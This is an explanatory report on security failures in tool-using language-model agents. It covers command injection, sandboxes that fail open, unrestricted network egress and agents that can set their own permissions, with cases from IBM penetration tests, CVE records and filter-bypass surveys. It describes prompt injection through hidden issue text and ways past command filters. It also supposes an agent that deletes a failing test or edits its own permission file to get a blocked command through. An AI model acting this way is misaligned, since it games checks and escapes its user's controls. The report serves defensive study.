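# Security risks of language models that use tools: command injection, fail-open isolation, unbounded egress and self-granting trust

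## How a language model acts through tools, and four ways its security fails

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file, send a message or change a database. An *agent* is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions in a loop towards a goal. For example, a developer can describe a fault to a coding assistant in ordinary English, and the assistant reads the source code, edits it and runs the program to check whether the edit worked. Agents bring a security problem that chatbots mostly lack, because their mistakes, and any instructions that strangers plant, can affect real machines.

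*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines agentic models by four abilities: they take in input from their surroundings, plan and carry out several steps, call external tools or run code, and update their memory based on the results. Tool use matters most for security because an agent that misreads a request may run the wrong command on a machine that holds passwords and customer records, while a chatbot would only print a wrong answer.

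In 2025, a team at IBM Research carried out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on two proprietary agent products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, argues that many agent vulnerabilities belong to classes of weakness that earlier computing systems also had. Defenders already know remedies for those classes, but some of the remedies work less well when a language model decides what to run.

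### The agent loop

The *agent runtime* is an ordinary program around the model that builds its prompt, carries out the actions it requests and enforces permissions. In a harmless example of how these parts work together, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test.

The runtime first assembles the prompt, a single long text that contains the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request and often a file of notes about the project. The model processes this text and emits a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here it names the tool for running commands and supplies the command that starts the project's tests. The runtime parses the request, checks it against its permission rules and perhaps asks the developer to approve it before running the command on the developer's machine. It then adds the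 tests' output to the prompt.

Suppose the error message the model sees on its next turn shows that a function returned a date with the day and month reversed. The model emits a tool call to read the relevant file, then one to edit a line, then one to rerun the tests. Each time, the runtime checks the request, executes it and appends the result. Once the tests pass, the model writes a reply with no tool call, and the loop ends. The model can act on the machine only through the runtime, so predictable code can limit what the model does even though nobody can fully predict its output.

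Some tools come with the runtime and others come from outside. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting them. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as tools for searching a company's bug tracker or querying its sales database. When a runtime connects to a server, it receives a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its arguments. It passes this list to the model, which can then choose among the tools. The model reads both the server's tool descriptions and the results it returns, and someone outside the developer's organisation may have written either.

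### Where the protections belong

Even the small repair above passes four places where a protection should stand.

One is just before the command interpreter. To run the tests, the runtime typically passes a line of text to a shell, the program that turns text into running programs. Shells give certain characters special meaning, so a single line can start several programs, and the options after a program's name can completely change what it does. Many runtimes therefore check the line against an *allowlist*, which blocks everything it doesn't name, or a *denylist*, which blocks only what it names.

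That check, however careful, covers only the command that starts the tests. The test suite is a program from the project folder, and once it is running it can do whatever its process can do. So the process should also be restricted, usually with a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, system functions and network addresses a program can reach.

Suppose next that the tests need a library the machine lacks, and the agent downloads it. The download sends traffic out of the machine, which is called *egress*. The same network access could also send a private file to a stranger's server, unless a rule at the network exit limits traffic to permitted destinations.

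All of these controls depend on settings that determine which commands need no approval, whether the sandbox is on, and which addresses the agent may contact. Some settings are stored in an administrator's policy or the developer's home directory, and others in the project folder, where a team can easily share them. The remaining protection applies to the settings themselves and is meant to prevent the project and the agent from writing the rules that restrict them.

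A fault at any of these places can do serious damage because of the authority the agent runs with. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of agents that run on a user's own computer. It points out that every stage of such a runtime executes with the full privileges of the person who launched it, and that no internal boundary contains a fault in one stage. It also argues that an agent can be unsafe even when each of its parts is sound. For example, a sandbox doesn't help if the runtime looks up the tool at a path outside it, and neither does a permission check if a plug-in's setup code has already run. Agents in a provider's cloud usually run under a service account instead of a person's, but that account may have access to far more than one person's files.

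### Instructions and data in one channel

Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. A database, for example, can receive a query and the customer's name to look up separately, so that no name can alter the query. A language model has no equivalent. The vendor's rules, the developer's request, the error message and the comments in a source file all reach it as one sequence of text. Runtimes label the parts, and model developers train models to give some labels more weight than others. This training makes a model more likely to respect the labels but doesn't guarantee that it will, so it is a weak basis for a security boundary.

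*Prompt injection* exploits this by placing text in material the model reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The text can come directly from a person typing into the system, or indirectly through a web page, bug report or file that the agent opens while working. In the failing-test example, a stranger's comment in a downloaded library would be enough. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general failure "instruction boundary collapse", meaning that the system does not separate directives that should control it from content that it should only process.

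Prompt injection has its own entry, *CWE-1427*, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of general types of weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. *CWE-1427* places the fault in how a product builds its prompts and classes it as a kind of command injection. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective, even though it explains that a model often has no way to tell a malicious instruction from a legitimate one. Sanitising can work when the input has a fixed form. In the entry's example, a chatbot compares two weaknesses that the user identifies by CWE number, an attacker adds an instruction after one of the numbers, and the developer fixes the fault by accepting only well-formed numbers. An agent that must read free text, such as bug reports, cannot restrict its input this way, so input screening can reduce the risk for most agents but cannot remove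 it.

The harm depends on what the model can reach. As MITRE notes, the result may be no worse than offensive output, but if the output feeds a code interpreter, an attacker may be able to run code remotely. The agent is then a *confused deputy*, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission named the system's billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

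The compiler received the file name from an identifiable user, so a better design could have checked that user's rights. That check is much harder with an agent, because all its tool calls come from the same model with the same authority, and nothing in a call records which sentence of the prompt led to it. An attacker can leave a malicious comment where the agent will read it without having an account on the developer's machine. Eykholt and colleagues call this a "controllable insider threat" because an agent writes and runs new code in response to outside input, whereas traditional applications expose functions that their designers fixed in advance.

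### Four classes of weakness

An outsider can influence a tool call through prompt injection, but whether the call does damage depends on the runtime and its surroundings, which researchers have studied much less. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 and found that 65.9% dealt mainly with the layer where input enters, including prompt injection. Only four papers (4.7%) dealt with the layer where the agent acts, which covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape. The reviewers consider this out of proportion to the real risk. A count of papers cannot settle that, but it shows how little the academic literature covered the four classes below.

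*Command injection* occurs when untrusted text reaches a command interpreter and makes it run something the designer did not intend. MITRE's *CWE-78*, the entry for operating-system commands, covers two programming errors. In the first, a program is meant to run one fixed command with an argument from outside, but fails to neutralise characters in the argument that start another command. In the second, a program lets its input determine the whole command because the programmer assumed that no untrusted party could supply that input. An agent with a general command tool lets the model's output determine the whole command by design, and a programmer who trusts that output overlooks that an attacker can influence it through prompt injection.

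A related entry, MITRE's *CWE-88*, covers argument injection, in which only the intended program runs, but outside text adds options that the designer did not foresee. MITRE illustrates it with a file-listing routine that screens out dangerous characters but accepts a name beginning with a dash, which the listing program then treats as an option. An allowlist of program names does not prevent this, because it does not restrict the options passed to an approved program. MITRE rates passing each argument separately, instead of building a single string, as highly effective. This works well when the designer knows which program should run, but it helps much less when the model legitimately chooses both the program and its options.

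With *fail-open isolation*, a program carries on without its sandbox when the sandbox cannot work. A protection *fails closed* if the program stops instead. MITRE's *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely", lists "Failing Open" as an alternative term and covers any product designed to fall back, after an error, to a less secure state than others available to it. According to the entry, the usual cause is a wish to "fail functional" and so hold down administration and support costs. Failing open appeals to makers of developer tools because users complain when a sandbox blocks all work on an unusual machine, but not when the tool silently runs without it.

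The entry is broad, and MITRE asks people to look for a better fit among narrower related entries before using it. For a sandbox that cannot start, CWE-455, which covers programs that do not exit after a failed initialisation, may well be closer. According to a January 2008 note in the entry, people rarely report design faults of this kind in public, so the label is also a poor guide to how often they occur.

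*Unbounded egress* means that no rule limits where outgoing traffic may go. CWE has no single entry for it. The nearest in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection from CWE published in April 2026, is CWE-918, server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches an address that someone else supplied without making sure that the request goes to the expected destination. Unbounded egress is broader because there is no expected destination, so a process with an open network connection can send data anywhere without a forged request. CWE probably lacks an entry because it describes weaknesses in products, while customers often set limits on outgoing traffic themselves, in a firewall or a container's network policy.

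*Self-granting trust* is a design in which the content or agent being checked can set its own permissions. The closest match is MITRE's *CWE-807*, which covers protection mechanisms that rely on an input an untrusted party can modify. MITRE's examples come from the web, such as a site that decides whether a visitor is an administrator by reading a cookie stored in the visitor's browser. A similar flaw can affect the *trust prompt*, the question a coding tool asks before it treats a folder's contents and settings as safe. If a file in the folder can turn the prompt off, the prompt provides no protection. CWE-807 fits less well when an agent edits its own permission file, because the entry assumes an untrusted party and the agent is working for the developer. However, outside text can steer an agent so easily that it is prudent to treat the agent as untrusted for this purpose.

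These four classes are a practical grouping, since each corresponds to a place where a defender can put a control. Other lists divide the risks differently. MITRE's selection for AI products contains 17 weaknesses, among them CWE-78, CWE-918 and CWE-1427, but not CWE-88, CWE-636 or CWE-807. Zhang and colleagues use five categories, including prompt handling and authorisation. The software-security foundation OWASP has a top ten for agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reported in December 2025, and the Five Eyes governments also have risk categories. Version 5.0 of the CWE catalogue, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October 2026, made major changes to 1,179 entries, so any mapping to CWE should include the version used.

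Similar flaws can carry different labels in vulnerability records. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public listing of vulnerabilities by weakness type, includes CVE-2026-35655, a flaw in the open-source agent OpenClaw. Before version 2026.3.22, OpenClaw accepted a request's own claim about a tool's identity, so an attacker could suppress the warning that should appear before a dangerous tool runs. The record carries CWE-807. CVE-2026-18733 affected Amazon's Strands Agents Tools before version 0.8.0. An injected instruction could make the tool call itself turn off the human consent step. This report classes both flaws as self-granting trust because the request could control the check meant to screen it, but GCVE lists the Amazon flaw under prompt injection, CWE-1427.

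Some records carry two labels. A flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon coding service, could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's hosted environment when the agent repeated crafted content back to the user. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists it under both CWE-78 and CWE-1427. Amazon has fixed the flaw, and customers don't need to do anything. Using both labels is more informative because it records how the attacker gets in and which check was missing. Anyone who counts agent vulnerabilities by CWE number will find all these labeling practices in the same data.

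### Two sources of harm

In the cases so far, an outsider steers the agent, but harm can also begin without an attacker. Suppose the agent in the example cannot find the reversed date. It might delete the test to make the failure disappear. Or, after the runtime blocks a command, it might edit the settings file so that the runtime allows the command next time. In both cases, the agent pursues the developer's request by means the developer would have refused. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish "endogenous" threats, which stem from flaws within the agent, from "exogenous" ones, which external adversaries initiate. They add a third group for threats that arise as agents interact with tools, people and one another.

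To defend against outsiders, a company can screen what its agents read and keep them away from unfamiliar repositories, but this does not make an agent less likely to overstep unprompted. Limits on commands, files, network destinations and permission settings help against both outside attacks and unprompted overstepping, because they restrict what the agent does, whatever the cause. MITRE takes a comparable view of weaknesses in general. It holds that the distinction between control and data may matter less than AI researchers suppose, because CWE characterises most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data.

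The permission settings need the most care. An outsider must first get text in front of the agent and then obtain a suitable tool call, but an agent that can already write to its user's files may need only one edit to expand its own permissions. Keeping strangers' files out of the settings solves only half of the problem if the agent can still change them.

The two sources can also be hard to tell apart afterwards. MITRE points out that in ordinary command injection, malicious activity may appear to come from the application or its owner, because the application runs the commands. With an agent, the log can show the same command under the same account whether it came from an injected instruction, a misjudgment by the model or a genuine request from the developer. To find out which it was, an investigator needs the list of commands and the full prompt at that turn, including everything the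 tools had returned.

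## Command injection: IBM's test of an assistant that fixes GitHub issues

The first product Eykholt and colleagues tested was an assistant that fixes bugs in projects on GitHub, a website where many software teams keep their code. People report bugs there by opening *issues*, which are posts that others can comment on. Almost anyone can open an issue in a public project, so an assistant that turns issues into code changes has to read text from strangers. This assistant could also run commands on its provider's servers.

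Installing the assistant adds special tags to a project, and a developer starts the assistant by applying one of them to an issue. In the *localization* stage, one or more agents receive the text of the issue, all its comments and a copy of the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. They look for the faulty code and suggest a fix in general terms, such as adding a check for missing values at a certain line. A judging module picks one suggestion, by majority vote or with a language model, and the assistant posts it as a comment. The *editing* stage follows if the developer has enabled editing and applies the tag for it. Agents write the code changes, a judge model selects one version, and the assistant returns it as a comment or as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a developer can review and accept.

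Eykholt and colleagues considered two attackers. A *contributor* can read the code and open issues but cannot change the repository, and so must plant instructions in an issue or comment and wait for a maintainer to unknowingly set off the attack by tagging the assistant. An *owner* has write access to a repository that uses the assistant, and can also put files in it. Owners matter as attackers because the assistant's servers belong to someone else and also handle other people's projects. They could wreck their own projects without an agent.

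The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy of the service in an isolated environment. Real attackers would have had none of these, although Eykholt and colleagues think a determined attacker could have learned much the same by using the product. The assistant made this easier by posting detailed feedback even when an injection failed. Anyone could also install it on a private project and practice there before attacking a real target.

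### What the testers reached

The agents had functions for browsing files and a terminal tool for running shell commands. The terminal tool parsed each command and checked it against an allowlist, refused certain options of the permitted commands, and rejected the symbols that redirect a command's output. The developers built the allowlist from the commands that agents had used most often in benchmark tests, minus those they considered dangerous. How often agents use a command is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it.

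A contributor could corrupt the assistant's fixes by filing a false bug report. The assistant did not try to reproduce reported bugs. It compared the error messages in the issue with its copy of the code, and when they disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. It could then alter its copy to match the invented bug, which influenced the fix it proposed. The original repository stayed unchanged unless a developer accepted that fix.

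Both kinds of attacker could also run code of their choice on the hosting platform. Instructions in an issue led the agents to call the terminal tool with permitted commands that could start other programs. Owners could do this more simply by storing a script in the repository and having the assistant run it.

The system had few defences beyond the filter. The agents' commands ran in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of its host. The testers opened a remote command session from inside the container to a server outside the company. They also found that the container could reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of the repositories that subscribed to the service. A post on one project's issue page could therefore expose the code of other projects.

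Eykholt and colleagues reported all this to the people responsible for the product, with technical detail to help them fix it. The researchers do not name the product or the fixes that followed.

### Why the filter failed

A command filter has to predict what another program will do with a line of text. That prediction can be wrong even when the filter works as designed.

One reason is that a shell rewrites a line in several steps before running it, so a filter that inspects the original line may be checking something quite different from what runs. The filter can partly correct for this by imitating the shell's steps, but it has to imitate all of them correctly, for every shell that might run the line.

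Perfect imitation would still not be enough, because many standard utilities can also start other programs or overwrite files. This is harmless when the user is already allowed to run anything, but it defeats an allowlist, which is meant to let someone run only the listed utilities. The assistant's developers knew of the danger, since they had banned some options, but other options of the same utilities had the same effect. To close the gap completely, they would have needed an accurate account of what every option of every permitted program does, updated whenever one of those programs changed.

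The developers also made the simpler mistake of letting the tool skip the denylist when a command matched the allowlist, so a forbidden command could pass if it was attached to a permitted one. Checking the denylist first, and checking every part of a line separately, would fix that.

Finally, no check on a command covers the project code that the command starts, and an owner can write that code.

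### Consent given too early

After the test, the IBM team asked the developers what other protections they had relied on. The developers said one was the tag, and that a user who applied it was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

The user could not see everything that the assistant would read. GitHub displays an issue as a formatted page, but the assistant received the raw text, and GitHub's formatting language lets that text include passages the page does not show. A careful reader could therefore approve an issue without seeing the instructions in it. Displaying the raw text before the user applies a tag would remove this problem.

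The tag would still not be a good form of consent, because the user applies it before the agents have chosen any commands. Even a user who has read the whole issue has approved only a bug report, and does not know which commands the agents will run.

An alternative is to ask the user about each command as it comes up, as many coding agents do. This fixes the timing, but people soon stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention.

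Anthropic also had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point in each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making that classifier the default, and people may take more care with their own code than with a stranger's test project. But reviewers would have to do several times better than these testers for human approval to serve as a main defence.

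People also write rules to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without approval. It counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules let a programming-language interpreter run anything, which is nearly as permissive.

A project can instead restrict whose words reach the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that ranks content by its author's standing. At the "approved" level, an agent working on a public repository sees what owners, members and collaborators have written, but not issues from first-time visitors. This would have stopped the contributor in the IBM test, but not the owner. It would also hide many useful bug reports from the agent, because first-time visitors often submit them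 to open-source projects.

### Monitoring that trusted the inside

The developers had also relied on the company's cloud infrastructure, which already hosted other applications and included logging and a monitor for unusual behaviour. The monitor did not flag the testers' activity because it treated traffic from external addresses as suspicious, whereas the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

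This assumption is sensible for an ordinary application, because an attack usually appears as strange requests from outside. It fails for an agent that outsiders can steer, because where an action comes from no longer shows that the company wanted it.

Better monitoring would compare what an agent does with the job it was given. An agent fixing a bug in one repository has no reason to open a command session with an unknown server or read the stored copies of other repositories. The monitoring system needs a record of which issue started the job and what the agent did at each step. Eykholt and colleagues found that systems did not always log this internal activity. Conventional logs did record the agents' effects on the machine, but in most cases nobody used them to stop an action in progress, because that would have slowed the agents down.

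### Other agents, the same weakness

*GuardFall*, a survey that the security company Adversa AI published on 30 June 2026, suggests that the weakness is widespread. The researchers examined eleven popular open-source agents that can run shell commands. They read each agent's source code to find its command filter, tested the filter with disguised or unusually phrased commands, and then attacked the agents while they were running with a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In ten of the eleven, the researchers could get a destructive command through to the shell in at least one documented configuration.

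The ten did not all fail in the same way, and some of them are much safer than others:

| Protection | Agents | What Adversa AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on the raw command | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly all test cases got through |
| Matching after splitting the command into parts | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 cases got through |
| No filter; the user approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once approval is automatic |
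| Container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protects the host by default, but not in "local" mode |
| Filter that models the shell's behaviour | Continue | None of 21 cases ran without permission |

The attack works only if the model goes along with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when the researchers asked for a destructive command directly, but often complied when the same command appeared to be a routine part of the project. The user must also have turned on automatic execution or switched off the container. Adversa AI points out that automated build systems commonly run agents in this way, because nobody is there to answer prompts. The survey did not cover closed products such as Cursor or Claude Code.

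Continue's filter splits a command the way the shell would and applies its rules to any commands nested inside. If it cannot determine in advance what part of a line will turn into, it prompts the user. It also refuses a short list of destructive commands outright. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could build something similar in two days. The filter adds several prompts per session for harmless commands, the kind of friction that leads people to turn prompts off. In the automatic mode of Continue's command-line version, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. The filter's protection therefore depends partly on a person answering prompts, with all the weaknesses that Anthropic measured.

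Denylists that users write themselves do no better. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 such lists from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They inferred what each author wanted to prevent from the operations the list blocked, such as reading or deleting certain files. They then used a language model to generate other commands with the same effect and ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that it worked. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked it missed at least one other way of doing it. An author would have had to add 217 commands on average to block file reading completely on a standard Linux system.

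These figures probably undercount the gaps, because the model cannot have thought of every alternative and the study left out network operations. They may also understate how useful the lists are. Someone who blocks the usual command for deleting files may only want to stop an agent from deleting them by mistake, and an agent that is not looking for a workaround will mostly use that command. But an attacker who has read the list, which is often in the public repository, needs only one gap. Chen and Lin's whole experiment took $25 in model fees and three hours of computing.

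### Cursor's allowlist

Allowlists can also fail, although they should work better because they refuse anything not listed. One example is a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The CVE Program's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-22708, reports that some built-in shell commands could run without being on the user's allowlist and without approval. Through prompt injection, an attacker could use them to change settings that trusted commands read when they start. A command that the user had allowed in advance or approved on the spot could then do something the user never intended.

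The record lists the flaw at 7.2 out of 10 ("High"), with six CWE labels, from command injection to external control of a system setting. When the record appeared on 14 January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation. Version 2.3 of Cursor fixes the flaw.

According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, researchers at Pillar Security reported the problem in August 2025, and a fix took about five months. Before the fix, the attack worked even with an empty allowlist. Cursor now requires approval for anything its parser cannot classify, which closes the routes that Pillar demonstrated. The technique had been public since 2020 but had attracted little interest, because an attacker already needed access to the victim's machine. Attackers no longer need that access when an agent reads a stranger's file and acts on it.

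Cursor has since made a mode called Auto-review its recommended default, and its *Run Modes* dates the change to 29 May 2026. In this mode, commands on the allowlist still run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Users can still choose an allowlist without the classifier. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes all these modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

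### Fixed operations in place of a shell

The most thorough remedy is to replace the agent's command line with a fixed set of operations, each of which takes arguments of a specified type. The localization stage of IBM's assistant might have needed only a few, such as listing the files in a folder, searching for a phrase and showing certain lines of a file. The runtime can check that a path lies inside the repository and that a line number is a number. The agent can't carry out an injected instruction to contact an outside server, because no operation does that.

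GitHub's Agentic Workflows apply this idea to changes on GitHub's own site. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent has read-only permission. To open an issue, for example, the agent submits a structured request, and a separate job with write permission carries it out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds that the system can limit which operations an agent may request and how many, and that it removes secrets from the output before publishing it. Because the agent never holds write credentials, a successful injection can't steal them from it.

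This approach makes agents less flexible. Developers have to foresee what an agent will need, and general-purpose coding agents are popular because they don't require that. The approach also can't make every operation safe. The editing stage ought to run the project's tests, for example, and a "run the tests" operation has no dangerous arguments but still executes whatever code the repository contains.

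When an agent needs to start programs, the runtime can start them directly, without a shell, and pass each argument separately. Because no shell rewrites the command, the filter checks the same program name and arguments that the operating system receives. The agent can no longer chain several programs in one line, which models often do, so developers must provide another way to do that or accept more steps. Running without a shell also doesn't stop permitted utilities from starting other programs.

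Neither measure would have prevented the corrupted repairs. To corrupt a repair, the contributor only needed the assistant to act on a false bug report and write a bad fix, and a well-formed request to open a pull request can contain a harmful change. An assistant that reproduced each bug before trying to fix it would be less likely to act on a false report, but a developer would still have to review its fix as carefully as a patch from a stranger.

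### Planning for the filter to fail

An agent that runs tests will sometimes run hostile code, so its environment should limit the damage. Eykholt and colleagues recommend an account with few privileges, restrictions enforced by the operating system's kernel, outgoing connections only to approved addresses, and containers without unnecessary tools or leftover secrets. They also recommend that access depend on the task, so that an attacker who ran code in a job for one repository could not open the copies of the others.

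*Sandboxing*, from the documentation for the Zed code editor, gives the practical reason for relying on the operating system. Rules about individual commands are of limited use when an agent tries to run a complicated script, but the operating system can block a forbidden action when the script attempts it. By default, Zed prevents its agent's terminal from using the network or writing outside the project. The agent can ask the user for a temporary exception and give a reason.

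Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. Docker's product, for example, gives the agent access to the project folder on the user's machine by default, so an injected command can still damage the code the agent is working on.

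Experts draw opposite conclusions from this about filters. According to Docker, Pillar Security argues that the industry should abandon allowlists and let agents run any command in an isolated environment. Adversa AI replies, in effect, that many developers run agents without isolation on their own machines, where their passwords and keys are stored. It regards a sound filter as the only protection that works there without users having to turn it on. Both criticisms have merit. In the IBM test, the filter failed and there was no second defence, while a sandbox doesn't protect users who have switched it off.

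A filter is worth keeping as long as nothing valuable depends on it alone. It stops many ordinary mistakes with little effort, because an agent that misunderstands its task usually tries the obvious command. Inside a sandbox, it can protect the project folder, which the sandbox leaves exposed. It can also reduce the number of approval prompts, so people may read each one more carefully. To do this safely, it should let refusals override permissions and block any line it can't fully interpret until someone approves it.

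A classifier based on a language model can supply some of the judgement that fixed patterns lack. Anthropic's classifier assesses an action's likely effect and whether the user asked for it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted there cannot reach it directly. In an early test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards.

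Filters can also help with the monitoring problem. Each refused command is tied to one job and one issue, and several refusals in a row are a good reason to check what the agent has been reading. The provider of IBM's assistant was well placed to use this signal, because even attackers who rehearsed on their own private projects would have run their failed attempts on the provider's servers.

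## Fail-open isolation: the Claude Code sandbox

In IBM's test, anyone who got past the command filter faced few further defenses. A sandbox should provide a second barrier. Claude Code gained one in October 2025, but users may believe it is protecting them when it is not. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default continues without it. For several weeks in 2025, a bug also left the network open for users who had meant to block it completely.

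### What the sandbox restricts

A sandbox enforces its limits through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, which can block the attempt no matter what the original command looked like. The limits also apply to every program the first one starts, so a test suite can't get around them by launching a script.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read nearly the whole computer. That includes files that hold passwords and keys, unless someone has listed those files as off limits, and Anthropic supplies no such list.

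The network limits matter because a program that has read a private key still needs a connection to send it anywhere. Commands can connect only through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against a list of permitted domains. The list starts empty. When a command requests a domain that isn't listed, the user usually decides whether to allow it, but in automatic mode a classifier decides.

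On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a built-in framework that checks a program's requests against a profile of rules and blocks all network connections except the one to the proxy. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a separate tool that relies on *namespaces*, a kernel feature that gives a program its own restricted view of the machine. A sandboxed command gets a network namespace with no connection to the real network, and a program called socat relays its traffic to the proxy.

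A sandbox must also limit contact with other programs on the same machine, since a confined program could otherwise use an unconfined one to get around its restrictions. On macOS, the sandbox blocks Apple Events, messages that one application can use to control another. On Linux, an optional filter blocks the local sockets that programs use to communicate with each other. The filter is based on seccomp, a kernel feature that restricts which system functions a program can call.

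The sandbox is off by default, and even when it works, it covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers and command hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) have the user's full access. To confine those too, an administrator has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

### When the sandbox cannot start

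macOS comes with everything the sandbox needs. On Linux, someone has to install bubblewrap and socat. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy also stops bubblewrap from creating namespaces until an administrator adds an exception. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so Windows users need WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows.

If a dependency is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, even when the settings enable it. If an administrator sets `failIfUnavailable` to true, Claude Code exits at startup instead. Anthropic added this setting in version 2.1.83, on 25 March 2026, about five months after the sandbox became available.

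The default has not changed. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 describes it, and only one entry in the release notes from then until 10 November concerns the fallback (Anthropic, 2026). That entry narrows the fallback for commands that users have excluded from the sandbox.

It is less clear whether Claude Code warns the user when this happens. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, Claude Code shows a warning before it runs commands without the sandbox. The October version no longer mentions a warning, but that may only be an editing change. The sandbox panel lists missing dependencies, but the user has to open it.

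Claude Code can also run a single command outside a working sandbox. When the sandbox blocks something a command needs, the model may retry the command with the sandbox off. The user has to approve the retry in manual mode, a classifier reviews it in automatic mode, and it runs without a prompt in the mode that bypasses permissions. A rule that already allows the command also approves the retry, so a rule someone wrote to save time inside the sandbox also lets the command run outside it. Administrators can remove the option by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Without a control like these, even a working sandbox can be useless, as in CVE-2026-42074, where the model could switch it off.

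### An empty list that blocked nothing

CIRCL's *CVE-2025-66479 (GCVE-0-2025-66479)* (2025), a copy of the official record, describes a flaw in sandbox-runtime, the open-source library on which Anthropic built the Claude Code sandbox. In versions before 0.0.16, the sandbox started but did not properly enforce network limits if the policy named no allowed domains, so sandboxed code could make outside connections.

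An allowlist with no entries should permit nothing, but the library treated an empty list as no restriction. The filter worked if a user permitted even one domain, but permitting none left the network open. No error appeared, because every connection succeeded. The `failIfUnavailable` setting did not exist yet, and it would not have helped because the sandbox was available.

Anthropic fixed the problem in an update on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The official advisory and the CVE record followed on 4 December. The advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), attributes the problem to a bug in the sandboxing logic and credits the GitHub user bendrucker with reporting it. It does not mention Claude Code.

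The record scores the flaw at 1.8 out of 10 ("Low") and labels it CWE-693, protection mechanism failure. The score assumes an attacker who already has high privileges on the machine and could obtain only limited information. Those assumptions suit an ordinary library better than an agent that outsiders can steer and whose commands can read most of the disk. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced the sandbox, warned that without network isolation a compromised agent could leak SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. However, the flaw could do harm only if the user had a policy with no allowed domains and something made the agent run a command that used the opening.

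Aonan Guan, a security researcher who later found another flaw in the same network filter, criticized how Anthropic disclosed this one to users. He told SecurityWeek that a team with the vulnerable configuration "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off" and got no notice afterwards. Anthropic had attached the CVE to a library that, in his view, most Claude Code users don't know exists. Anthropic responded to SecurityWeek about the later flaw, saying it had found and fixed it before Guan reported it in April 2026.

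Guan's complaint is fair. The update protected users from then on, but installing it gave them no reason to check where their agents had connected in the previous weeks or to replace keys that might have leaked. An administrator searching vulnerability records for Claude Code would probably miss the advisory, because it lists the vendor as "anthropic-experimental" and the product as "sandbox-runtime".

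Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in the company's other products, established isolation tools have been dependable, while the part that failed was the company's own proxy. CVE-2025-66479 fits this pattern, because the error was in the newer code that specified what the operating system should restrict.

### Fail-safe defaults

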